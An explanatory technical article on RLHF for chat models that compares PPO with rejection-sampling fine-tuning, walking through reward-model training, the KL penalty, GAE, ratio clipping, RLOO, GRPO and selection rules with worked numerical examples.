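# Proximal Policy Optimization and Rejection-Sampling Fine-Tuning in RLHF for Chat Models

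## The step in RLHF where the two methods compete

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its replies. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions in a way people like. OpenAI made the method famous with ChatGPT in 2022, and the companies behind most leading chat models have used it since. A developer first uses many human judgements to train a separate model that scores replies, then uses the scores to train the chat model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and rejection-sampling fine-tuning are competing methods for the second step.

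### From raw text model to reward model

Training a chat model starts with a pretrained model, which has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model can supply many facts but does not behave like an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B supplies the right name, then continues with unrelated political facts and stray text from web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and related training, answers in two sentences.

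Developers begin closing that gap with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect example replies and train the model to give those replies higher probability. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that became standard. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting models are called InstructGPT.

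Demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and many qualities that matter in a chat model, such as tone or harmlessness, have no single correct example to copy. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one. So the next stage collects comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply.

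From these pairs the developer trains a reward model. This is usually a language model whose final layer now produces a single number, r, for a prompt and a reply. For each pair, training minimises the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If both replies get the same score, the model is in effect giving even odds on which one the human preferred, and the loss is 0.69. A lead of one point for the chosen reply corresponds to a 73% chance and a loss of 0.31. If the rejected reply leads by a point instead, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the human choice.

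This formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score changes nothing. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers choose the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The distance between scores affects a method that weighs the reward against some other quantity, but not one that picks the best of several replies, which uses only their order.

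The reward model is also fallible. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group 69.6% of the time. This was close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another, but the models still mispredicted almost a third of the choices.

### More reward, limited drift

The final stage needs no new human labels. The InstructGPT team ran it on about 31,000 unlabeled prompts, and the reward model scored the replies in place of the contractors. This stage updates the policy, which in reinforcement learning is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over replies y to a prompt x.

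Simply pushing the score as high as possible would be a mistake, given how often the reward model errs. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and measure how far the policy has moved from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = the average, over replies y drawn from π, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favours replies that the reference model would rarely have given. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always returns one particular reply, which the reference model produced once in a hundred draws, is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, away. The standard aim of the final stage is then to maximise

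average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the price of drift. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for including the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the replies close to those on which the reward model learned to judge. They also showed what happens when the price is too low. They trained a range of summarising policies with different values of β and asked people to rate the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavy optimisation the reward model's predictions ended up running opposite to human preference.

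PPO pursues this aim directly. The policy writes a reply to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores it, with a deduction for drift. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in the reply. The update makes tokens more likely if they led to a better outcome than the critic predicted and less likely if they led to a worse one, so the model also learns from bad replies. PPO limits how much any one update can gain from changing the policy, and the updated policy then writes the next batch of replies.

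Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the scores to filter the model's own replies. The model writes several replies to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the developer keeps the best and discards the rest. The model then trains only on the kept replies, with the same loss used for human demonstrations. This requires no critic and, in the basic recipe, no drift penalty. Drift is limited indirectly, because the model imitates only text it could already produce.

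Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes the two methods as differing in breadth and depth. Suppose a developer has the compute to generate 160,000 replies. Rejection sampling might use one version of the model to generate 16 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, then train on the best reply to each prompt. PPO in its usual form would generate one reply each time it visits a prompt, learn from all 160,000 replies, and update the policy many times along the way. Repeating the rejection-sampling cycle with the newly trained model narrows the difference, as the Llama 2 team noted of its own training.

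### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

The term "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and accepting or rejecting each draw to imitate one that is harder to sample. Language-model researchers borrowed the term for two different procedures that begin with the same steps.

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged. Each time a user asks a question, the system draws N replies, scores them and returns the top one. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws and scores replies in the same way, but does so before release and then trains the model on the selected replies, so that the finished model can answer with a single draw. The *Llama 2* report describes its method as going "one step further" than reranking, because it also updates the model's weights. This update may not preserve the whole benefit of best-of-N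 sampling, since a model trained on the selected replies may still write an ordinary reply to a new prompt.

Results for best-of-n sampling at answer time can be mistaken for evidence about rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on the selected answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, then compared two ways of improving it with the same reward model. Compared with the answers of the plain imitation-trained model, people preferred the best of 64 answers 68% of the time and a PPO-trained model's answers 58% of the time. No model in the experiment was trained on the selected answers, so the result doesn't show that rejection-sampling fine-tuning beats PPO, even though the paper calls the winning method "rejection sampling (best-of-n)". Nakano and colleagues' explanations include the extra computation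 used to make 64 attempts, and the chance to visit different websites in each attempt and judge the findings with hindsight. A fine-tuned model that answers only once has neither advantage.

Best-of-N sampling and rejection-sampling fine-tuning are still confused with each other. Lambert separates them carefully and stresses that best-of-N does not change the model, yet his chapter on rejection sampling as a training method lists WebGPT, which used best-of-N, among the works that used the training method.

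### How the two methods reached chat models

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human comparisons of short stretches of play, and Schulman and colleagues published PPO as a general reinforcement learning algorithm. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI later combined the two ideas, using PPO to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. The reinforcement learning took considerable compute, about 320 GPU-days for their 6.7-billion-parameter model. In 2022, InstructGPT applied the same method to general instructions. Contractors preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and OpenAI then trained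 ChatGPT by nearly the same procedure.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning descends from expert iteration, a method for training game-playing programs, and also goes by that name. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used the method to train a program to play the board game Hex. A slow search simulated thousands of games per move to find strong moves, a fast neural network learned to imitate them, and the improved network guided the next search. The finished program, which combined the network with search, beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning replaces the search with drawing many replies and keeping the best. The rules of Hex determine who has won, but a reward model only estimates how good a reply is, and repeated cycles can compound its mistakes.

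Other methods now compete with PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023) trains on pairs of better and worse replies and needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO, 2024) keeps the loop but removes the critic. Instead, it draws a group of replies to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. In mid-2025, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* called DPO and GRPO the "gold standard" for this kind of training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO as the previously dominant approach and notes a shift towards methods without a critic. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of a modern training recipe, and uses GRPO to represent reinforcement learning.

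The older comparison is still relevant because these newer recipes involve the same choice between training on all replies and training only on the best. GRPO, like PPO, learns from every fresh reply, including the poor ones. Rejection sampling, which keeps only the best replies, is still widely used to make training data. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 replies per prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest for SFT. DeepSeek alternated between the two kinds of update to train R1, a model designed to reason at length. By Lambert's account, its developers ran reinforcement learning, used rejection sampling to build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

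Researchers are still comparing reinforcement learning and rejection sampling directly. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a counting task and found GRPO ahead by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the set of prompts. This result may not transfer to chat models, because a program checked the answers in the counting task, while the reward for chat models is an imperfect estimate of human preferences.

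### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of the two updates is informative to the extent that everything else is held constant. Both methods should start from the same well-tuned model. Nakano and colleagues report that careful tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between their imitation-trained baseline and the reinforcement-learning model. If the starting model is poorly tuned, a method can look better than it is by making gains that better tuning would also have produced.

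Both methods should also use the same reward model, though even a shared one can favor one of them. WebGPT's reward model was trained mostly on outputs from the imitation-trained model and from best-of-N sampling, with few from PPO. The paper suggests that this may have made the reward model harder for best-of-N to exploit than for PPO. The prompts should also match in number and difficulty.

The sampling budget is hard to equalise because equal numbers of replies do not mean equal computation. In the example of 160,000 replies, both methods generate the same amount of text, but PPO also trains on all of it and maintains a critic, while rejection sampling trains on a sixteenth. A study therefore has to state whether it holds the number of replies or the computation constant. Even *Is it RL or Data?*, which fixed its hypotheses and success criterion before any training began, matched the number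 of replies on only two of its three prompt sets.

Tuning effort is the hardest condition for readers to check. PPO has many settings and can do badly when they are wrong, whereas rejection sampling has few. A team that spends a week on each method may compare a good rejection-sampling run with a mediocre PPO run.

Finally, the reward model used in training is a poor judge of the results, since both methods optimize for its scores. Human judgments can also be affected by length. Stiennon and colleagues found that longer summaries accounted for about a third of their larger model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. Model size can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of training algorithms changed between models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so even a careful result at one size may not hold at another.

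## How a PPO update works on a language model

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In both settings, an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. To apply PPO to a language model, developers treat each token as an action, and the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the state. The only randomness in this environment comes from the policy's sampling, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

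### The four networks

PPO typically keeps up to four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024, *Back to Basics*). Training updates the policy and the critic, while the other two stay frozen.

The critic is usually another language model that outputs a number. According to Lambert, the InstructGPT team set the standard by starting the critic from the weights of the reward model, which already carries information about what people like. Other developers start from the SFT model and attach a new, untrained output layer. The choice of starting weights can affect results considerably.

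The update also needs the probability that the policy assigned to each token when it generated the reply. The training program can store these probabilities with the text, so a fifth network isn't needed to compute them. Papers write the policy that generated the reply as π_old, which is easy to confuse with the reference model, π_ref. The old policy changes with every batch, while the reference model usually stays the same for the whole run.

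### Sampling and scoring

The policy generates each reply one token at a time until it produces a token that marks the end, and the reward model then scores the finished text. Developers usually cap the length of replies to save computation, so a policy that often hits the cap produces many unfinished replies. These are unlike the text the reward model was trained on, which makes their scores unpredictable. Lambert writes that the usual remedy is to score only replies that reach the end token and give the others a fixed penalty.

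### Subtracting the KL penalty

The program next charges the policy for drift. For each token it takes the logarithm of the probability the policy gave that token, divided by the probability the reference model gives it. It multiplies this log-ratio by β and subtracts the result from the token's reward. Over the whole reply, the penalised reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

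If the reward model gives a reply a score of 1.0, β is 0.01, and the log-ratios of its tokens add up to 20 nats, the penalty is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, which leaves a reward of 0.8. With β at 0.05, the penalty would be 1.0 and the reward would be zero.

A log-ratio of 20 nats means that the policy was about 485 million times more likely than the reference model to write this exact reply. Small differences per token can produce a ratio this large. A 100-token reply reaches 20 nats if the policy makes each token about 22% more likely on average, and the penalty is then only 0.002 points of reward per token.

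The log-ratio of a single reply is negative when the reference model assigns it a higher probability than the policy does, and the penalty then becomes a small bonus. Since the KL divergence is the average of these log-ratios, the program can estimate it from the text it has already sampled. Early implementations adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target. According to Lambert, most recent ones keep β fixed.

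Ouyang and colleagues found that, even with the penalty, PPO lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. They recovered much of the loss with a variant called PPO-ptx, which mixes in updates that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text. Their contractors liked its answers no less than those from PPO alone.

### Dividing one score among many tokens

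The penalty for drift slightly lowers or raises the reward at every token, but the reward model's score appears only at the last token. A 300-token reply may score well because of one well-chosen fact near the beginning. This is an example of the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, the difficulty of identifying which actions led to a late reward.

One solution gives every token credit for all the reward that follows it. This points the policy in the right direction on average, but any single reply is a noisy guide, because a poor sentence gets credit for the good ones after it. PPO uses the critic to reduce the noise. Let V(s_t) be the critic's prediction just before token t, and r_t the reward at that token. The change in outlook that the token brings is

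δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Developers of chat models nearly always set it to 1 because the score applies to the whole reply. If a token raises the critic's forecast from 0.4 to 0.8, its δ is +0.4, even though the score is still many tokens away. The δ values for a reply add up to the total reward minus the critic's first forecast, so the critic spreads that difference across the tokens.

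The critic's forecasts can be wrong, so PPO combines them with the rewards that actually arrived. The method is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It estimates each token's advantage as

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the immediate change in the forecast counts. At λ = 1, the sum reduces to the reward that actually followed minus V(s_t), so the critic serves only as a baseline.

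To illustrate the difference, we can ignore the drift penalty and consider a four-token reply that receives a score of 1.0 at its last token.

| Token | Critic's forecast before it | δ | A with λ = 0 | A with λ = 0.95 | A with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.20 | +0.45 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.30 | +0.26 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.40 | +0.59 | +0.60 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

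The second token lowered the critic's forecast from 0.7 to 0.4, but the reply's final score was above 0.7. The update makes that token less likely with λ = 0, because the forecast fell, and more likely with λ = 1, because the final score beat the earlier forecast. Which update is better depends on whether the token introduced a real flaw that later tokens repaired or the lower forecast was a mistake.

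Schulman and Moritz's team describe the choice of λ as a trade-off between bias and variance. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the advantage estimate is noisy but correct on average, however inaccurate the critic is. Lower values of λ reduce the noise but introduce bias from the critic's errors. The team considers bias more dangerous because more samples can average out noise, whereas a biased estimate may lead training to a poor solution no matter how much data there is.

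A common setting for language models is λ = 0.95, which behaves quite differently from λ = 1 over a long reply. The prediction error at the final token has a weight of 0.36 for a token 20 places earlier, and less than one ten-thousandth for a token 200 places earlier. The training signal for early tokens in a long reply therefore comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's forecast, and it is poor if the critic is poor. In Ahmadian and colleagues' RLHF runs, λ = 1 worked best.

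The critic learns from the same batch. Its target for each token is the estimated advantage plus its earlier prediction, and training reduces the squared difference between that target and its current prediction. Many implementations also rescale the advantages in a batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before updating the policy.

### Taking clipped gradient steps

The basic policy-gradient step pushes each token's log-probability up or down in proportion to the token's advantage. An advantage of +2 gives twice the upward push of +1, and a negative advantage gives a downward push.

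Replies are expensive to generate, so PPO usually takes several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, however, the policy differs from the one that wrote the replies. To correct for this, the program weighs each token by the ratio

ρ = π(y_t|s_t) / π_old(y_t|s_t)

which starts at 1 and moves as the policy changes. This correction is not safe by itself. Nothing stops the program from raising ρ further and further for every token with a positive advantage, on the evidence of a single batch. An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), set a hard limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, but its calculations were complicated. PPO replaces the limit with a simpler objective, which the program maximises on average over the tokens:

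min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The clip function returns ρ unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer of those two limits. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

| ρ | A | ρA | Clipped ρ × A | Objective (the lower) | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No push |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Push down |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Push up |
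| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No push |

In the first row, a good token is already 50% more likely than when the policy sampled it. Raising ρ to 1.6 would leave the objective at 1.2, so the gradient is zero. In the second row, a bad token has become more likely, perhaps because updates to similar tokens also raised its probability. The objective is −1.5 and would improve if ρ fell, so the full gradient still pushes the token's probability down. The bottom two rows mirror these cases.

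The objective therefore stops rewarding a change that has gone far enough in the intended direction, but still corrects a change in the wrong direction. The min makes this correction possible. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the min and found that the method performed extremely badly, because a token whose probability had moved the wrong way and left the range no longer had a gradient to bring it back.

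Schulman and Wolski's team chose the clipped objective after comparing it with alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39. That KL penalty was based on distance from the old policy, whereas RLHF developers use one based on distance from the reference model, together with clipping.

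The effect of clipping depends on how many gradient steps the program takes on each batch. Lambert describes one to four as common. With a single step, ρ always equals 1, so clipping never takes effect and the update is an ordinary policy gradient with a critic. Tülu 3 used four passes over each batch for its models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

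### Why clipping does not bound the drift

With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can still change by more than 20% in an update. Schulman and Wolski's team claimed only that clipping "removes the incentive" to move the ratio of new to old probability outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. Wang and colleagues proved that clipping does not bound how far the policy can drift from the version that generated the batch, although Lambert's textbook says it does.

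Once a token's probability ratio leaves the clipping range in the favourable direction, its own gradient is zero, but all tokens share the same weights, so the gradients of other tokens can still push the ratio further out. Momentum, which makes an optimiser continue partly in the direction of its previous steps, can do the same. On simulated control tasks with ε = 0.2, Wang and colleagues saw ratios above 4 on almost every task. In a million samples, the condition under which the overall update pushes a clipped ratio further out held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. These figures may not carry over to language models, where updates tend to be gentler, but the proof that an update can push a clipped ratio further out does not depend on the task.

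PPO computes the ratio only for the token the policy wrote, so a ratio inside the clipping range gives little information about the rest of the distribution. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the policy wrote the first. An update that changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 leaves the ratio at exactly 1, although the third token is now 250 times less likely. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is about 1.2 nats, and it grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero.

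Monitoring the ratios is still useful. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) notes that keeping them between, for example, 0.5 and 2.0 would bound the total variation distance, another measure of change. Clipping alone does not guarantee such a range. Many implementations therefore add early stopping, which skips the remaining steps on a batch if the KL divergence from the old policy grows too large. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) relies on both clipping and early stopping to bound how far the policy moves while a batch is reused.

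Drift also builds up from batch to batch, because each new batch resets π_old to the current policy and every ratio returns to 1. If ten successive batches each raised a token's probability by 20%, the token would become about six times likelier, going from 5% to 31%, without its ratio ever leaving the clipping range. Only the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. In RLHF, this penalty probably restrains the policy more than clipping does, since many runs take one step per batch and Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping seldom took effect in their runs.

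### Sampling again

After the steps on a batch, the program discards the replies and generates new ones with the updated policy. PPO's samples are thus nearly on-policy, because each reply comes from the current policy or from a version a few steps old. But in the simplest arrangement, the processors that train the policy are idle during generation, and one very long reply can delay a whole batch.

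Larger systems generate replies and train the model at the same time on separate processors, and accept replies from a slightly outdated version of the model. The generation and training software may also give the same token slightly different probabilities, even with identical weights. Developers often correct for this difference with a second ratio, capped at a value such as 2 so that no single token dominates the update.

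### RLOO and GRPO, which need no critic

The critic takes up memory, needs training of its own and may mislead the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a chat model has little need of it, since the reward model judges only complete replies. They treat the entire reply as a single action. The policy gradient then multiplies the reward of each reply by the gradient of its log-probability:

R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x)

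This is REINFORCE, a much older algorithm. If every reply scores between 5 and 6, the update raises the probability of every sampled reply, and the policy learns which is best only from small differences between large increases. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward solves this, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the reply. The average of b × ∇ log π(y|x) over replies drawn from the policy equals b times the gradient of the summed probabilities, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1.

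PPO's critic is one source of such a baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) takes the baseline from other replies instead. The policy writes K replies to the same prompt, and each reply's baseline is the mean reward of the others:

A_i = R_i − (the sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1)

Suppose four replies receive rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Each reply's baseline is the mean reward of the other three, and its advantage is its own reward minus that baseline. The first reply has a baseline of 0.33 and an advantage of +0.67. The second has an advantage of +0.13, and the last two have −0.40 each. Leaving a reply's own reward out of its baseline keeps the policy gradient estimate unbiased.

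RLOO drops the critic, and therefore GAE. It also drops the ratio and the clipping, so in its basic form it takes one step per batch. It keeps the KL penalty, which it subtracts from the reward of the whole reply. Every token in a reply receives the same advantage, so RLOO doesn't estimate which tokens contributed to the score. Like rejection-sampling fine-tuning, it starts by scoring several replies to one prompt, but it learns from all of them.

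GRPO also compares replies within a group. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set it out, the advantage of each reply is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The four rewards above have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.33, which gives advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Including the reply's own reward in the mean matters little, because for a group of size G, the centred reward is exactly (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, and adjusting the learning rate can offset this constant factor.

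Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. If the rewards had been 0.55, 0.51, 0.47 and 0.47, a tenth as far apart, the RLOO advantages would have been a tenth as large, but the GRPO advantages would not have changed. GRPO therefore gives a nearly tied group as much weight as one with widely spread rewards. This can help when a program checks the answers, because a group with one success among many failures may be the most useful to learn from. But when a learned reward model supplies the scores, tiny differences may be mostly noise, and GRPO amplifies them. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, which makes its advantages equal to RLOO's up to the constant factor.

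GRPO keeps more of PPO than RLOO does. It drops the critic and GAE and gives every token in a reply the same advantage, but it keeps the per-token ratio and clipping, so it can reuse a batch. Its standard form also moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss. Many developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers remove that penalty.

Both methods need at least two replies per prompt, whereas PPO can learn from one. They also learn nothing from the rewards when every reply in the group scores the same. Such ties should be rare with a reward model that returns a decimal number, but they are common when a program marks answers right or wrong, because the policy may solve an easy problem in every reply or fail a hard one in every reply.

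## How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model only on the best of its own replies. In his textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert counts it among the most widely used and least documented methods for training on preferences, and notes that it has no standard implementation. Published versions follow the same basic steps but differ in how they select replies and how often they sample new ones from the model.

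### One round, from prompts to update

A developer starts by choosing prompts. The simplest option is to reuse the prompts from SFT, though Lambert warns that this can cause some overfitting. For Llama 3, Meta used prompts it had gathered while collecting human preferences.

The current model then generates K replies to every prompt. Its weights don't change during this step, so the developer can use software built only for fast generation. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's changes to this step, including a memory-management technique called PagedAttention, more than doubled its speed.

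Next, the reward model scores every reply and a selection rule picks the ones to keep. The model trains on these with the usual SFT loss:

L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

The sum includes every token of every kept reply but excludes the prompt tokens. If the model gives the next token of a kept reply a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss, and raising the probability to 0.5 cuts this to 0.69. The reward model's scores affect training only through the choice of replies, since they do not appear in the formula.

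Selecting high-reward replies produces most of the gain. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) tested this on German-to-English translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. Training on all the model's own translations, good and bad, along with the original human ones, raised the average reward only from 70.9 to 71.9 out of 100. Four training steps on increasingly strict selections from the same pool raised it to 77.8. These are reward scores, not human ratings, but the comparison separates the effect of selection from that of extra training. Lambert suggests a similar check for any new setup, in which a second model is trained on randomly chosen replies. If the model trained on the reward model's choices does no better, the reward scores are not giving a useful signal.

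The developer can stop after one round or repeat the process with fresh replies from the new model. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes the repeated version as learning from best-of-K sampling, which itself improves because a better model writes better top replies.

### Best per prompt or best overall

Suppose the model has written three replies to each of three prompts, and the developer wants to keep three replies in total. The reward model gives these scores:

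| Prompt | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Keeping the best reply to each prompt selects the replies that scored 0.90, 0.75 and 0.40. Keeping the best three overall selects those that scored 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. Two of these answer the easy prompt, one answers the medium prompt and none answer the hard one, because even the worst easy reply outscores the best hard reply. Over thousands of prompts, choosing the best replies overall would fill the training set with tasks the model already handles well. Choosing per prompt keeps the hard prompt, but trains the model to imitate a reply that may only be the best of three poor ones.

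Ranking across prompts also relies on comparisons the reward model wasn't trained to make. Its loss depended only on score differences between replies to the same prompt. Adding one point to the scores of all three replies to the hard prompt would leave that loss unchanged, but those replies would then be the top three overall. Dong and colleagues call comparisons across prompts "meaningless" for this reason and rank within each prompt. They add that overall ranking uses samples more efficiently when scores are comparable across prompts.

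Scores are comparable across prompts when a program checks the answers, since every correct answer earns 1. Hard prompts can still drop out of the training data, because a problem the model never solves provides no examples. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each coding problem, then kept at most 10 correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. An earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), gives the model the correct answer to a problem it has failed and prompts it to generate the reasoning. When Singh and colleagues tried this, they got many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

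Another common rule keeps every reply that scores above a threshold. In the table, a threshold of 0.7 keeps the same replies as choosing the best three overall, so it also drops the hard prompt. A developer can combine a threshold with per-prompt selection by keeping the best reply to each prompt only if it scores high enough.

The developer selects the replies before training on them, so they can read the selection and remove bad replies. In an early run by Dong and colleagues, the reward model scored replies containing emoji and the # sign too highly, and the policy soon began using them throughout its text. The team noticed that the selected replies were becoming less varied, and fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected replies.

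### How statistical rejection sampling differs

Unlike rejection sampling in statistics, keeping the top-scoring reply does not reproduce a chosen target distribution. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, developed a method that does, called statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO). Its target is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

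which is the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and the KL penalty for a given β. The SFT model, which here serves as the reference model, writes candidate replies, and the procedure accepts each one with probability

exp((r − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. The chance of drawing a reply and then accepting it is the product of π_ref(y|x) and this probability, which is proportional to the target. The match becomes exact only as the number of candidates grows without limit. Liu and colleagues used 64.

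For the easy prompt in the table, β = 0.5 gives the three replies initial acceptance probabilities of 1, 0.82 and 0.61. With β = 0.05 they are 1, 0.14 and 0.007. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary selection of the top scorers, and as β grows, it accepts everything. Liu and colleagues recommend a small β only when the reward model is accurate and robust. In tests on summarising Reddit posts, they tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. The reward model used in training gave the highest scores to the results from β = 0.5, not to those from β = 0, which always takes the top scorers.

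RSO also differs in that it trains on pairs of replies. Liu and colleagues reduced the 64 candidates to 8, paired them, used the reward model to pick the better reply in each pair, and trained with DPO-style losses. Because the losing replies contribute to the update, RSO is closer to DPO than to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, despite its name.

### The main settings

A larger K gives the reward model more replies to choose from, with diminishing returns. *Llama 2* measures the potential gain as the gap between the best and the median score, which widens as K rises. Dong and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much picking the best of K can add to the average reward, which grows only with √(log K). Going from 8 replies to 32 quadruples the sampling but raises the limit by 29%. In their runs, the same increase in K raised the final model's reward from 2.18 to 2.33.

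The temperature controls how varied the replies are. Before each token, the program divides the model's raw scores for the possible tokens by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at temperature 1, they have about 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.7, and 0.74 and 0.26 at 1.3. A higher temperature gives a wider range of replies to select from, but it makes the typical reply worse.

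Sampling more replies per prompt (a larger K) can make up for the lower rewards at a higher temperature. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the best of 8 replies from the starting model had an average reward of 3.41 at temperature 0.7 but only 2.48 at temperature 1. Drawing 32 replies at temperature 1 raised the average to 3.43, and the finished model wrote more varied text. They advise using the highest temperature that still gives sensible replies and a larger K.

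The best temperature can also change during training. For a *Llama 2* model that had already undergone RLHF, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 replies. This is likely because training had concentrated the model's probability on fewer replies, so it needed a higher temperature to produce the same variety. The team concluded that developers with a limited budget should readjust the temperature during training.

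Each new round can start from the latest model or from the base model. Restarting from the base model doesn't necessarily lose earlier progress, because the improved model generates the new training replies. Singh and colleagues compared the two options on coding problems. Both did about equally well on the kind of problem used in training, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate coding test. The *Llama 2* team also restarted each round, while Dong and colleagues continued from the latest model.

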